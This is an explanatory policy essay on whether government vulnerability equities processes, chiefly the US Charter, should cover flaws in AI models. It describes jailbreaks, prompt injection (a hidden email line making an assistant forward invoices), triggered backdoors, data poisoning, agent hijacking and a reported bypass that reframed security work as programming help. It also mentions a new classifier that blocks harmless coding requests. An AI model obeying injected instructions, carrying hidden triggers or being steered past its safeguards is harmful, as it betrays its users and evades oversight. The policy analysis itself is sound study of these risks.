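# Whether vulnerability equities processes should cover flaws in AI models and machine learning systems

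## What an equities process decides, and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A vulnerabilities equities process is how a government decides what to do with a security flaw that one of its agencies has found and that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody else knows about. The "equities" are the different agencies' interests in the decision. If the government tells the vendor (the company or volunteer project behind the product), the vendor can fix the flaw and make users safer, but the fix also stops spies, detectives or soldiers from using it to get into a target's machine. If the government stays silent, it can still use the flaw, but users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. Specialists call a second, independent discovery "rediscovery". A zero-day is a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about and that has no patch.

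Officials designed vulnerability equities processes around ordinary program code, where a programmer makes a mistake and the vendor later ships a corrected version. AI systems contain such code and such mistakes, but they also contain models, whose behaviour comes from training on data and which can fail in ways that no programmer wrote. For example, a chatbot can give help that its developer trained it to refuse, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. Whether an equities process should cover these failures depends on what the process does and what kind of failures they are.

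The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (15 November 2017), usually called the Charter, sets out detailed public rules for the American procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure, which gives way only to "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. It also states that the government did not create the flaws, and that even if it disclosed everything at once, other actors would still discover flaws and might exploit them.

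Rob Joyce, then the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, defended this middle position in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, which the White House published when the Charter came out. He argued that telling vendors about every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" because criminals and hostile states would keep collecting flaws. He also thought it irresponsible to withhold every flaw, though he said that many nations do so and that he knew of none that discloses every flaw it finds. He added that American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws adversaries were using, since the United States cannot see what its adversaries have found. Joyce gave no figures to support this claim about how often two parties find the same flaw.

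### How a case moves through the process

When an agency finds a flaw in a widely used router, the flaw qualifies for the process only if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known, terms that the Charter defines in an annex. The agency must notify the Executive Secretariat of a qualifying flaw "as soon as is practicable". The secretariat circulates cases and keeps the records. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs it under an instruction to stay neutral and independent, although the NSA's own signals intelligence arm is among the parties that could lose from disclosure. The submitting agency has to describe the flaw, name the affected products and recommend either disseminating the information, which means telling the vendor, or restricting it, which means keeping it within the government, and perhaps its partners, for the time being.

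The Charter sets deadlines for the steps that follow. Within one business day of acknowledging the submission, the secretariat must alert a contact in each participating agency and ask whether that agency has an equity at stake. An agency that claims one must say within five business days whether it agrees with the recommendation. If any agency disagrees, experts from the submitting agency meet with it and the secretariat within seven business days. If they can't agree, the participants draw up options for the Equities Review Board.

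The board is the body that decides. It meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent, and ten departments and agencies sit on it:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- State
- Justice
- Homeland Security
- Energy
- Defense
- Commerce
- the CIA

Commerce now also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The board ratifies the recommendation of the agencies concerned when they have agreed. If they have not, and the board cannot reach consensus either, it votes. An agency with an equity then has five business days to contest the result. A contested case goes up through the National Security Council, and any disclosure waits until the council's process has settled the dispute. The Charter sets no deadline in days for the board and calls only for quick and timely decisions. A disputed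 case could take thirteen business days to reach the board, which meets once a month.

If the decision is to disseminate, the submitting agency normally informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible, and then checks how the vendor responds. If the vendor declines to act or acts too slowly for the risk, the government may take other steps to limit the harm. If the decision is to restrict, the board reviews the flaw every year until the vendor has been told, the flaw has become public or something else has mitigated it. An agency that sees somebody exploiting a restricted flaw must report this immediately, and discussion must begin no later than the business day after the secretariat learns of it.

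Between telling the vendor and telling nobody, the Charter names several other options:

- The government can pass advice on mitigation to certain organisations without revealing the flaw behind it.
- It can limit its own use of the flaw.
- It can inform other American agencies and allied governments at a classified level.
- It can let the vendor find out by indirect means.

These options matter more for AI than they may seem to, because telling the vendor and waiting for a patch is the least suitable option for some AI flaws.

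### What the agencies weigh

Annex B of the Charter lists the considerations that should inform every decision, and agencies may add others. It assumes that the government has detailed private knowledge of a flaw in a private vendor's commercially available product.

| Heading in Annex B | What the agencies ask |
|---|---|
| Threat | Where and how widely do people use the product? How many products or versions have the flaw? Would threat actors exploit it if they knew? |
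| Vulnerability | What access does an attacker need first? Is this flaw enough to do harm by itself? How likely are others to find or acquire it? |
| Impact | How far do users rely on the product's security? How bad are the consequences, and what does the attacker gain? Will adversaries work backwards from a patch to the flaw? Will enough users install the patch to outweigh what attackers learn from it? |
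| Mitigation | Do settings, other mechanisms or standard good practice already reduce the risk? Will the vendor or someone else produce an effective patch? How many systems will get it, how soon, and how many never? Can defenders detect exploitation? |
| Operational value | Can the flaw support intelligence collection, cyber operations or the gathering of evidence? What has it yielded, what might it yield later, and how well does it work? |
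| Operational impact | Does it help against cyber threat actors or high-priority targets, or protect soldiers and civilians? Is there another way to the same result? Would disclosure expose sources or methods? |
| Commercial | What would it do to relations with industry if the government's knowledge came out? |
| International partnership | What would it do to relations with other countries? |

Under the Charter, the case for disclosure depends largely on what a patch would achieve. Four of the defensive items concern whether a patch will exist, whether users will install it, whether attackers will learn enough from it to outweigh the protection it gives, and whether adversaries will reverse-engineer it.

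### What the Charter counts as a vulnerability

Annex A defines a vulnerability as "a weakness in an information system or its components" that "could be exploited or impact confidentiality, integrity, or availability of information". The three examples it gives, "system security procedures, hardware design, internal controls", do not include program code.

Under the Charter, a flaw is newly discovered if the government "discovers a zero-day vulnerability or new zero-day vulnerability information" after 16 February 2010, the date of the policy that the Charter replaced. Agencies may still submit flaws found earlier. The Charter defines a zero-day as a vulnerability "unknown to the vendor, exploitable, and not publicly known". A vulnerability is publicly known if "the vendor is aware of its existence" or if "vulnerability information can be found in the public domain", for instance in published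 documentation, on the internet or in trade journals. A flaw that only the vendor knows about therefore counts as publicly known and stays out of the process.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle newly found flaws, criticises these definitions in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process*. It finds the word "exploitable" unclear, since a weakness that nobody could exploit would hardly be a vulnerability. It also maps the process onto a model that tracks six facts about a flaw: whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public and whether attacks have been seen. The equities process applies in only two of the possible combinations, those where the first five answers are all no. The flaw remains useful for offence in 24 combinations, because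 it works until users have installed a fix.

According to the same page, the process decides only whether the vendor hears about the flaw. When the public hears and whether a fix arrives are matters for coordinated disclosure, the wider practice in which a finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. An ordinary bug that goes through coordinated disclosure usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product.

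The Charter binds all parts of the US government, including the military and contractors. It covers government and commercial off-the-shelf products, other commercial information systems, open-source software and industrial control systems. Its unclassified text does not mention artificial intelligence. Annex B does not mention online services, although the accompanying White House fact sheet did. MDL (2017), in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter*, quotes the fact sheet as describing a decision about a flaw in a company's "product or service", and "service" is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

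Four things fall outside the evaluation altogether:

- a device that someone has configured badly, or has configured to favour availability, ease of use or resilience over security;
- "misuse of available device features that enables non-standard operation";
- the abuse of tools, techniques and scripts meant for engineering or configuration, to add to or reduce what a device does for possibly nefarious ends;
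- the finding that a device or system "has no inherent security features by design".

How far these exclusions apply to AI is disputed, especially for jailbreaks. The Charter also has exceptions for flaws that may be kept out of review because of partner agreements or sensitive operations, in categories described in a classified annex. Agencies report these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The board also does not adjudicate flaws found during security research or incident response that the finders intend to disclose rapidly.

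### Four kinds of flaw in an AI system

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model reproduces patterns in its training data. *Security & Privacy*, from the textbook Machine Learning Systems, explains that ordinary software processes data only temporarily, whereas a machine learning system encodes what it extracts from the data in lasting parameters. Weaknesses can therefore arise where a conventional bug hunter would not look. According to AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, many of them lie in the data, the learning process or the mathematical properties of the model.

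The most systematic classification of AI vulnerabilities is *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND. It examines generative AI systems from the training data through the layers of the model to the user interface. The paper identifies 31 classes of vulnerability and concludes that most are fundamentally different from traditional software flaws and that many can be only partly patched.

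The distinction that matters for an equities process is between model flaws and infrastructure flaws. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's learned behaviour or weights, or in the safeguards around it. An infrastructure flaw is an ordinary code bug in the software that trains, stores, serves or connects models. "Flaw" is a safer word than "vulnerability" here because people disagree about whether a given model flaw meets the Charter's definition of a vulnerability.

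Jailbreaks and prompt injection are the model flaws that ordinary users are most likely to have encountered. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a toxin might answer if the request is set inside a long piece of fiction. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of request. Finding a jailbreak takes some patience but not necessarily any programming. The trade magazine FedTech's *How Does AI Affect Cyber Resilience for Federal Agencies?* (2026) describes how people with bad intentions can probe a model with structured queries and follow-up questions until they work out where its guardrails are.

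In prompt injection, an attacker can hide instructions in material that the model will read, without interacting with the model directly, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might open an email containing a hidden line that tells it to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and then forward them. Alhajjar and colleagues identify the context window (the text a model processes when it answers) and the systems that fetch documents into it as major points of exposure.

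Both weaknesses lie partly in the weights, because the model has learned to respond to such text, and partly in safeguards such as input and output filters. The developer can retrain the model or tighten the filters. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can restrict what the model can access, so that it cannot carry out an injected order to forward invoices. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or update existing copies, so each person who runs a copy has to repair it.

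A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code except when a certain company's name appears in the file, in which case it leaves out a check on user input. Testers who never type that name would see nothing wrong. The software company Red Hat says backdoors are inserted during training or fine-tuning, especially when a team starts from a third party's checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. Because the backdoor is in the weights, removing it falls to whoever can retrain or replace them. A firm that downloaded the checkpoint may have neither the original training data nor much idea of what to look for.

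Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, an attacker might fill a public forum with false advice about a medicine, knowing that developers copy the forum for training, so that a model trained on it repeats the advice. The security firm NCC Group points to systems that scrape training data from the open web without enough validation and to those that learn from users' ratings of their answers. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't have to involve a trigger, and someone with direct access to the weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. The flaw begins in the data and, after training, is in the weights as well. The dataset's maintainers can delete the bad entries, but that doesn't fix models already trained on them, which only their developers can retrain. Alhajjar and colleagues rate training data as the riskiest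 component overall, because one poisoned dataset can carry a lasting weakness into many deployments.

Infrastructure flaws are the familiar case. The trade publication Dark Reading reported a bug in Ray, a platform for spreading machine learning work across many computers, that let an attacker read any file on the system. Another, in the H2O machine learning platform, let an attacker's code run when somebody imported a model. Both flaws were in program code, and each platform's maintainers patched them. The H2O attack arrived inside a model file, but the flaw was in the software that opened the file, so fixing that software was enough. One type of flaw can also lead to another. NCC Group gives the example of training data kept in an insecure storage bucket, a conventional weakness that can result in a poisoned model.

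Official language does not always distinguish code from models. A June 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" in their existing vulnerability management. The order does not define the phrase, so a reader could take "software" to include or exclude a model's weights.

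### Flaws in AI, and bugs that AI finds

Most of the current argument about AI and the equities process concerns the number of ordinary software bugs that AI systems now find, rather than flaws in the AI systems themselves. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that a coming surge in such finds requires changes to how the United States retains vulnerabilities for offensive cyber operations. One government response is already in place. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that grew out of an executive order of 2 June. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War manage it together. Companies take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse checks AI-generated bug reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones on for repair.

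These proposals respond to real pressure. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported in November that security staff had named the previous month "Black October" because of its run of newly found flaws. One flaw, discovered with heavy AI assistance, led the NSA to patch an internal communications system, and the patch took the system down. That was the only outage of the period that anyone had publicly tied to AI. Several others, including some at airlines and a bank, had other explanations or causes that were still unclear.

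In these cases AI finds the flaw, which is a coding mistake of the kind the Charter was written to cover. The difficulty is whether a board that meets monthly can keep up with the volume. A universal jailbreak poses a different problem, even if a government finds only one a year, because officials must first decide whether it is a vulnerability, who the vendor is and what telling the vendor would achieve. The two debates overlap when an AI system finds a bug in software that runs AI. Such a bug is an infrastructure flaw regardless of who or what found it.

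## How governments have handled AI model flaws so far

Governments have so far dealt with flaws in AI models by testing the models under agreements with developers, publishing evaluations and, once, imposing an export control. They appear to have done all of this without the Equities Review Board.

### Flaws found under testing agreements

Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), regularly attack AI systems with the developers' consent. AISI is the British government's laboratory for testing advanced models. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) that it was among the first companies to enter voluntary agreements.

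CAISI's most concrete finding was a pair of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*, a summary of OpenAI's post, the vulnerabilities could let a sophisticated attacker get past the agent's protections and remotely control the computer systems it had access to. The attack combined ordinary software exploits with agent hijacking, in which an attacker diverts the agent from its user's task, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them.

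The British institute tested continuously instead of delivering a single report. Another summary of the post, BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes weekly rounds since May 2025 in which AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using tools that OpenAI does not offer the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* similarly reports that both bodies tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. All of this information comes from the companies, which have little reason to publicise a finding they were slow to fix.

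OpenAI fixed its agent within the time the Charter gives the Executive Secretariat just to notify other agencies of a case. CAISI may not have needed a review at all, because the Charter exempts security researchers who intend to disclose rapidly. If the NSA's signals intelligence arm had found the same two flaws, it might have wanted to keep them secret. At least part of the attack relied on ordinary code bugs, so the agency would have struggled to argue that the Charter did not apply.

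AISI has since found more powerful attacks, and it has not kept them all private. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an automated method that AISI developed in February 2026 for finding jailbreaks in models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. AISI researchers published the method in a paper. In April, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An intelligence agency might well have wanted to keep such a general method secret, but AISI's job is to help developers build better safeguards.

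### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI also publishes the weaknesses of foreign models. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

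It is unclear whether CAISI warned DeepSeek before publishing its results. Advance warning would have done less good than it did for ChatGPT Agent, since other people were already running their own copies of the model. Publication at least let those people switch to another model. The Commerce Department also used the results politically, presenting them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Success rates like these reveal to attackers that a model is weak, which was hardly a secret for a widely used open-weight model, but they don't reveal a new attack technique.

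### The Claude Fable 5 case

The most consequential case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It went only to trusted partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that blocked potentially harmful hacking requests.

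Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

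Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards. When the model refused security work, they presented the same work as ordinary programming help. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that Amazon alerted the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. Amazon did not confirm this.

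On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

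#### Two accounts of the same day

Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specifics. It believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said that the jailbreak was narrow and that they had offered only "verbal evidence" of it. The company had reviewed a demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases.

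David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined, and the administration reluctantly imposed the control but would lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks also argued that any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon is serious.

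Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June. The two accounts are compatible if officials made the request, Anthropic answered that the flaw did not justify a recall, and officials took this as a refusal. The time the company had to reply matters more. The person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters said the administration first contacted the company that same Friday. If so, the request, the refusal and the order all came within one day, and Amodei may have had to answer before his engineers had properly examined the written report.

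The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. According to Dawn, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Semafor's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks's account and the suspicion about China call for different remedies, because a patch to Fable 5's filters would not have addressed a leak of Mythos.

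Anthropic and the government had also clashed earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who said export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted, told CyberScoop in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

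#### How serious the jailbreak was

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon research after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she reported that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into scripts that tested the patches took several manual steps. She concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, and that no fix could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

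Many of her colleagues agreed with her. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* counted nearly 150 signatures on an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting bugs, and that other commercial and open-source models, some of them Chinese, could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the research, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. The signatories could judge what current models do in general without being able to assess what Amazon had shown.

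Anthropic later ran the comparison itself and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is the most direct evidence on severity, although it comes from the party with the most to gain from it. The administration published no competing analysis, and CNAS, writing while the models were still offline, described the severity as contested. The public evidence favours the view that the jailbreak gave an attacker little that was new, but it does not rule out that officials had further information about Mythos or China that they chose not to release.

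#### The terms of the return

Talks ran almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not explain the phrase. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

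Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which acted as though the old safeguards had failed. That decision is hard to reconcile with CAISI's assessment, if Anthropic reported it accurately.

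Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It said it would notify the government when it identifies a significant jailbreak and hand over the new safeguard for independent testing. It also promised to share threat intelligence reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which neither companies nor officials had in June.

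The episode affected other developers too. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the government requested this.

### The Fable 5 decision against the Charter's steps

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the Fable 5 decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. Such letters do not require formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications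 and have seats on the Equities Review Board.

Under the Charter, the agency that took charge of Amazon's report would have had to describe the flaw in writing, name the affected products and recommend whether to tell the vendor. Other agencies could then have objected. Someone would probably have asked how many products had the flaw, a standard consideration under the Charter, and that question would have led directly to the other models that could do the same thing, although Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. The submission would have gone to other agencies and not to Anthropic, but officials would at least have had a written description to give the company when they told it to fix something.

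The Charter's timetable would have been much too slow for anyone who believed the danger was real. If one agency had submitted the jailbreak on 12 June and another had objected, the case could have met every deadline and still not reached the board until about 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back. Officials could have moved faster, since the deadlines are upper limits and the board can meet early in urgent cases. But an agency that fears foreign spies are about to use a model will not want to wait five business days for comments.

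Even if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the case probably would not have qualified, because a zero-day must also be unknown to the vendor. Anthropic knew of the jailbreak by the evening of 12 June, three days after the release, and from then on the Charter would have treated it as publicly known. The process could have applied only in the short time between Amazon's report to the government and the government's call to Anthropic.

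The Charter allows the government to take other steps if a vendor will not act. It does not list those steps, and an export control could be one of them. But it assumes that the vendor has received the information and had some chance to respond, and Anthropic says it had hours and no written evidence. The Charter also creates no new power to take a product off the market, so Commerce would still have needed a separate legal basis.

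Commerce's legal basis for the order was shaky. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Kessler's bureau treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but they never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries to restrict every foreign national in the world. Representative Sam Liccardo questioned the new use of export controls in a letter of 18 June, which his office published. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

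An equities review would have created a fuller written record and involved more agencies, but it would not have settled the main dispute, because nobody proposed keeping the jailbreak secret. Amazon had reported it, Anthropic knew about it, and the government wanted it fixed. They disagreed about how dangerous it was and whether the model should stay on sale in the meantime, and the board is not meant to decide the second question.

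### What Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle cover

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new framework for AI security, on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under Section 3, developers can voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. The section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

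Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Kessler told the hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the order's process. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

Section 2(d) of the order created a clearinghouse, which became Gold Eagle, to deal with "software vulnerabilities". The order does not mention jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoned data or backdoors. It also does not mention the equities process or require agencies to hand over flaws they would prefer to keep.

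Some descriptions of the clearinghouse are broader than the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes centralising information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". Axios wrote in June, before the launch, that the clearinghouse would likely sort reports about jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the White House announced Gold Eagle in July, it mentioned only cyber vulnerabilities and the patching of software and networks.

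A researcher could still report a model flaw, such as a universal jailbreak. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, explains that reports come in through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can file one, anonymously if they like, and VINCE's operators refer it to Gold Eagle for sorting and repair. An infrastructure flaw would clearly count as a vulnerability, but neither the order nor the White House announcement specifies whether the engineers who receive a jailbreak would treat it as one, pass it to the developer or set it aside.

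Anthropic listed its promise to take part in the clearinghouse alongside its promise to report jailbreaks, which may mean that it expects to report them there. But its models also find large numbers of bugs in other people's software, and this alone would be a good reason to join, so the promise doesn't settle whether the clearinghouse will handle jailbreaks.

Even if Gold Eagle accepted jailbreaks, its procedures would fit them badly. According to Steptoe, reported vulnerabilities and suggested remedies are posted publicly on VINCE. This works once a patch exists, but posting a jailbreak before the developer has found a reliable defence would show people how to bypass the model's safeguards. At the launch, a senior White House official said administrators were still building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported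 clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also said the effort depended on a 2015 information-sharing law, due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

The day after the launch, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, together with the NSA and Japan's computer emergency response centre, issued guidance on running a coordinated disclosure programme. The guidance is meant for software manufacturers and online service providers, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Most people use AI models as online services, so a chatbot company could follow the guidance without first deciding whether a jailbreak is a software flaw.

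### The British and Chinese rules

Britain also has a published equities process, which GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, set out in November 2018. Like the American Charter, it starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. It was published four years before ChatGPT was released and was not designed with jailbreaks in mind. AISI, which finds most of the jailbreaks the British government is publicly known to have found, is part of the science ministry, not GCHQ. AISI's agreements with developers govern what it does with its findings, so in practice these may never go through the equities process, even if its wording would allow it.

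China regulates the vendor instead. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides network products must report a vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Network products include hardware and software, so the program code around a Chinese chatbot is clearly covered. Whether a jailbreak of the model counts as a vulnerability in a network product is a matter of interpretation, much as it is under the Charter. If the ministry decided that it did, Chinese developers would have to report jailbreaks of their models within two days of learning about them, probably before they had fixed them.

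### Who learns of a flaw, and who decides

Under the testing agreements, the government finds the flaw and the developer learns of it next. With Fable 5, an outside company found the flaw, officials heard about it, and Anthropic had to work out what to fix from a phone conversation and a report it believed was the right one. Since July there has been a third route, because Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks it finds itself.

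That promise exposes a gap in the Charter, whose process excludes flaws that the vendor already knows about. Suppose Anthropic reports a jailbreak to officials and needs three weeks to build a defence. During those weeks, the Charter would not require a review before an agency used the jailbreak, even though the public did not know about it and no fix existed. There is no evidence that an agency has done this. In principle the same gap exists for ordinary software, and the Charter's drafters had little reason to worry about it, but AI companies are now promising the government a regular supply of such reports.

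Very few people have made these decisions. CAISI's testers reported their findings to OpenAI, and the Commerce Secretary signed the Fable 5 letter, both without the departments that would have voted in an equities case. CAISI and the bureau that issued the letter both belong to Commerce, so one department took part in testing Fable 5 before its release, restricting it and judging the repair.

These cases are also a biased sample. They are public because somebody told the developer, published the results or switched off a product. An intelligence agency that found a jailbreak in a foreign model and secretly used it would do none of these things, so the public cases cannot show how often governments keep model flaws to themselves.

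## The case for bringing AI flaws into the equities process

AI systems are information systems because they take in information, process it on computers and return more of it. Government agencies will learn of flaws in these systems as they test them, buy them and spy on people who use them. Without a rule, the agency that finds a flaw decides alone whether to warn the developer, and an intelligence agency will tend to prefer keeping the flaw for spying. An equities process would at least require written records and deadlines and give other departments a say.

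The case for including AI flaws requires only that one agency wants to use a flaw that another wants fixed, however closely a jailbreak resembles a coding mistake. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) warned that an attack developed on one model may work on several others, which makes such conflicts likely. Suppose an NSA analyst studying an assistant used by a foreign ministry finds a hidden instruction that makes it forward documents, and the same instruction works on an assistant used by American banks. The NSA has a reason to keep the flaw secret, but the Treasury has a reason to warn the banks. If nobody submits the flaw for review, the Treasury may never hear about it.

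The armed forces have an interest in fixing AI flaws as well as exploiting them, since they also rely on AI. Dempsey quotes Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, who said that if an adversary introduced uncertainty into any part of an AI-based process, the force would be "kind of dead in the water".

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the Equities Review Board would decide better than a single agency. Several of the board's members have intelligence or military duties, and the public cannot see how it decides individual cases. But even a board that usually sided with the intelligence agencies would leave a record that a congressional committee could request.

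### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to treat AI flaws like other security flaws predates ChatGPT, but it was mostly about researchers reporting flaws to companies.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked how to disclose an "AI 0-day", including whether AI researchers should adopt a norm of telling affected parties before publishing, whom they should tell and how much notice they should give. It also asked what would count as "patching" an AI system, and whether people should presume AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary.

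The affected parties in the paper are the developers of an algorithm and the companies using it. The paper then mentions governments as possible funders of bounties for flaws in open-source machine learning software. Its passage on AI zero-days doesn't cover what an agency should do with a flaw it would like to keep secret, although the White House had published the Charter only three months earlier.

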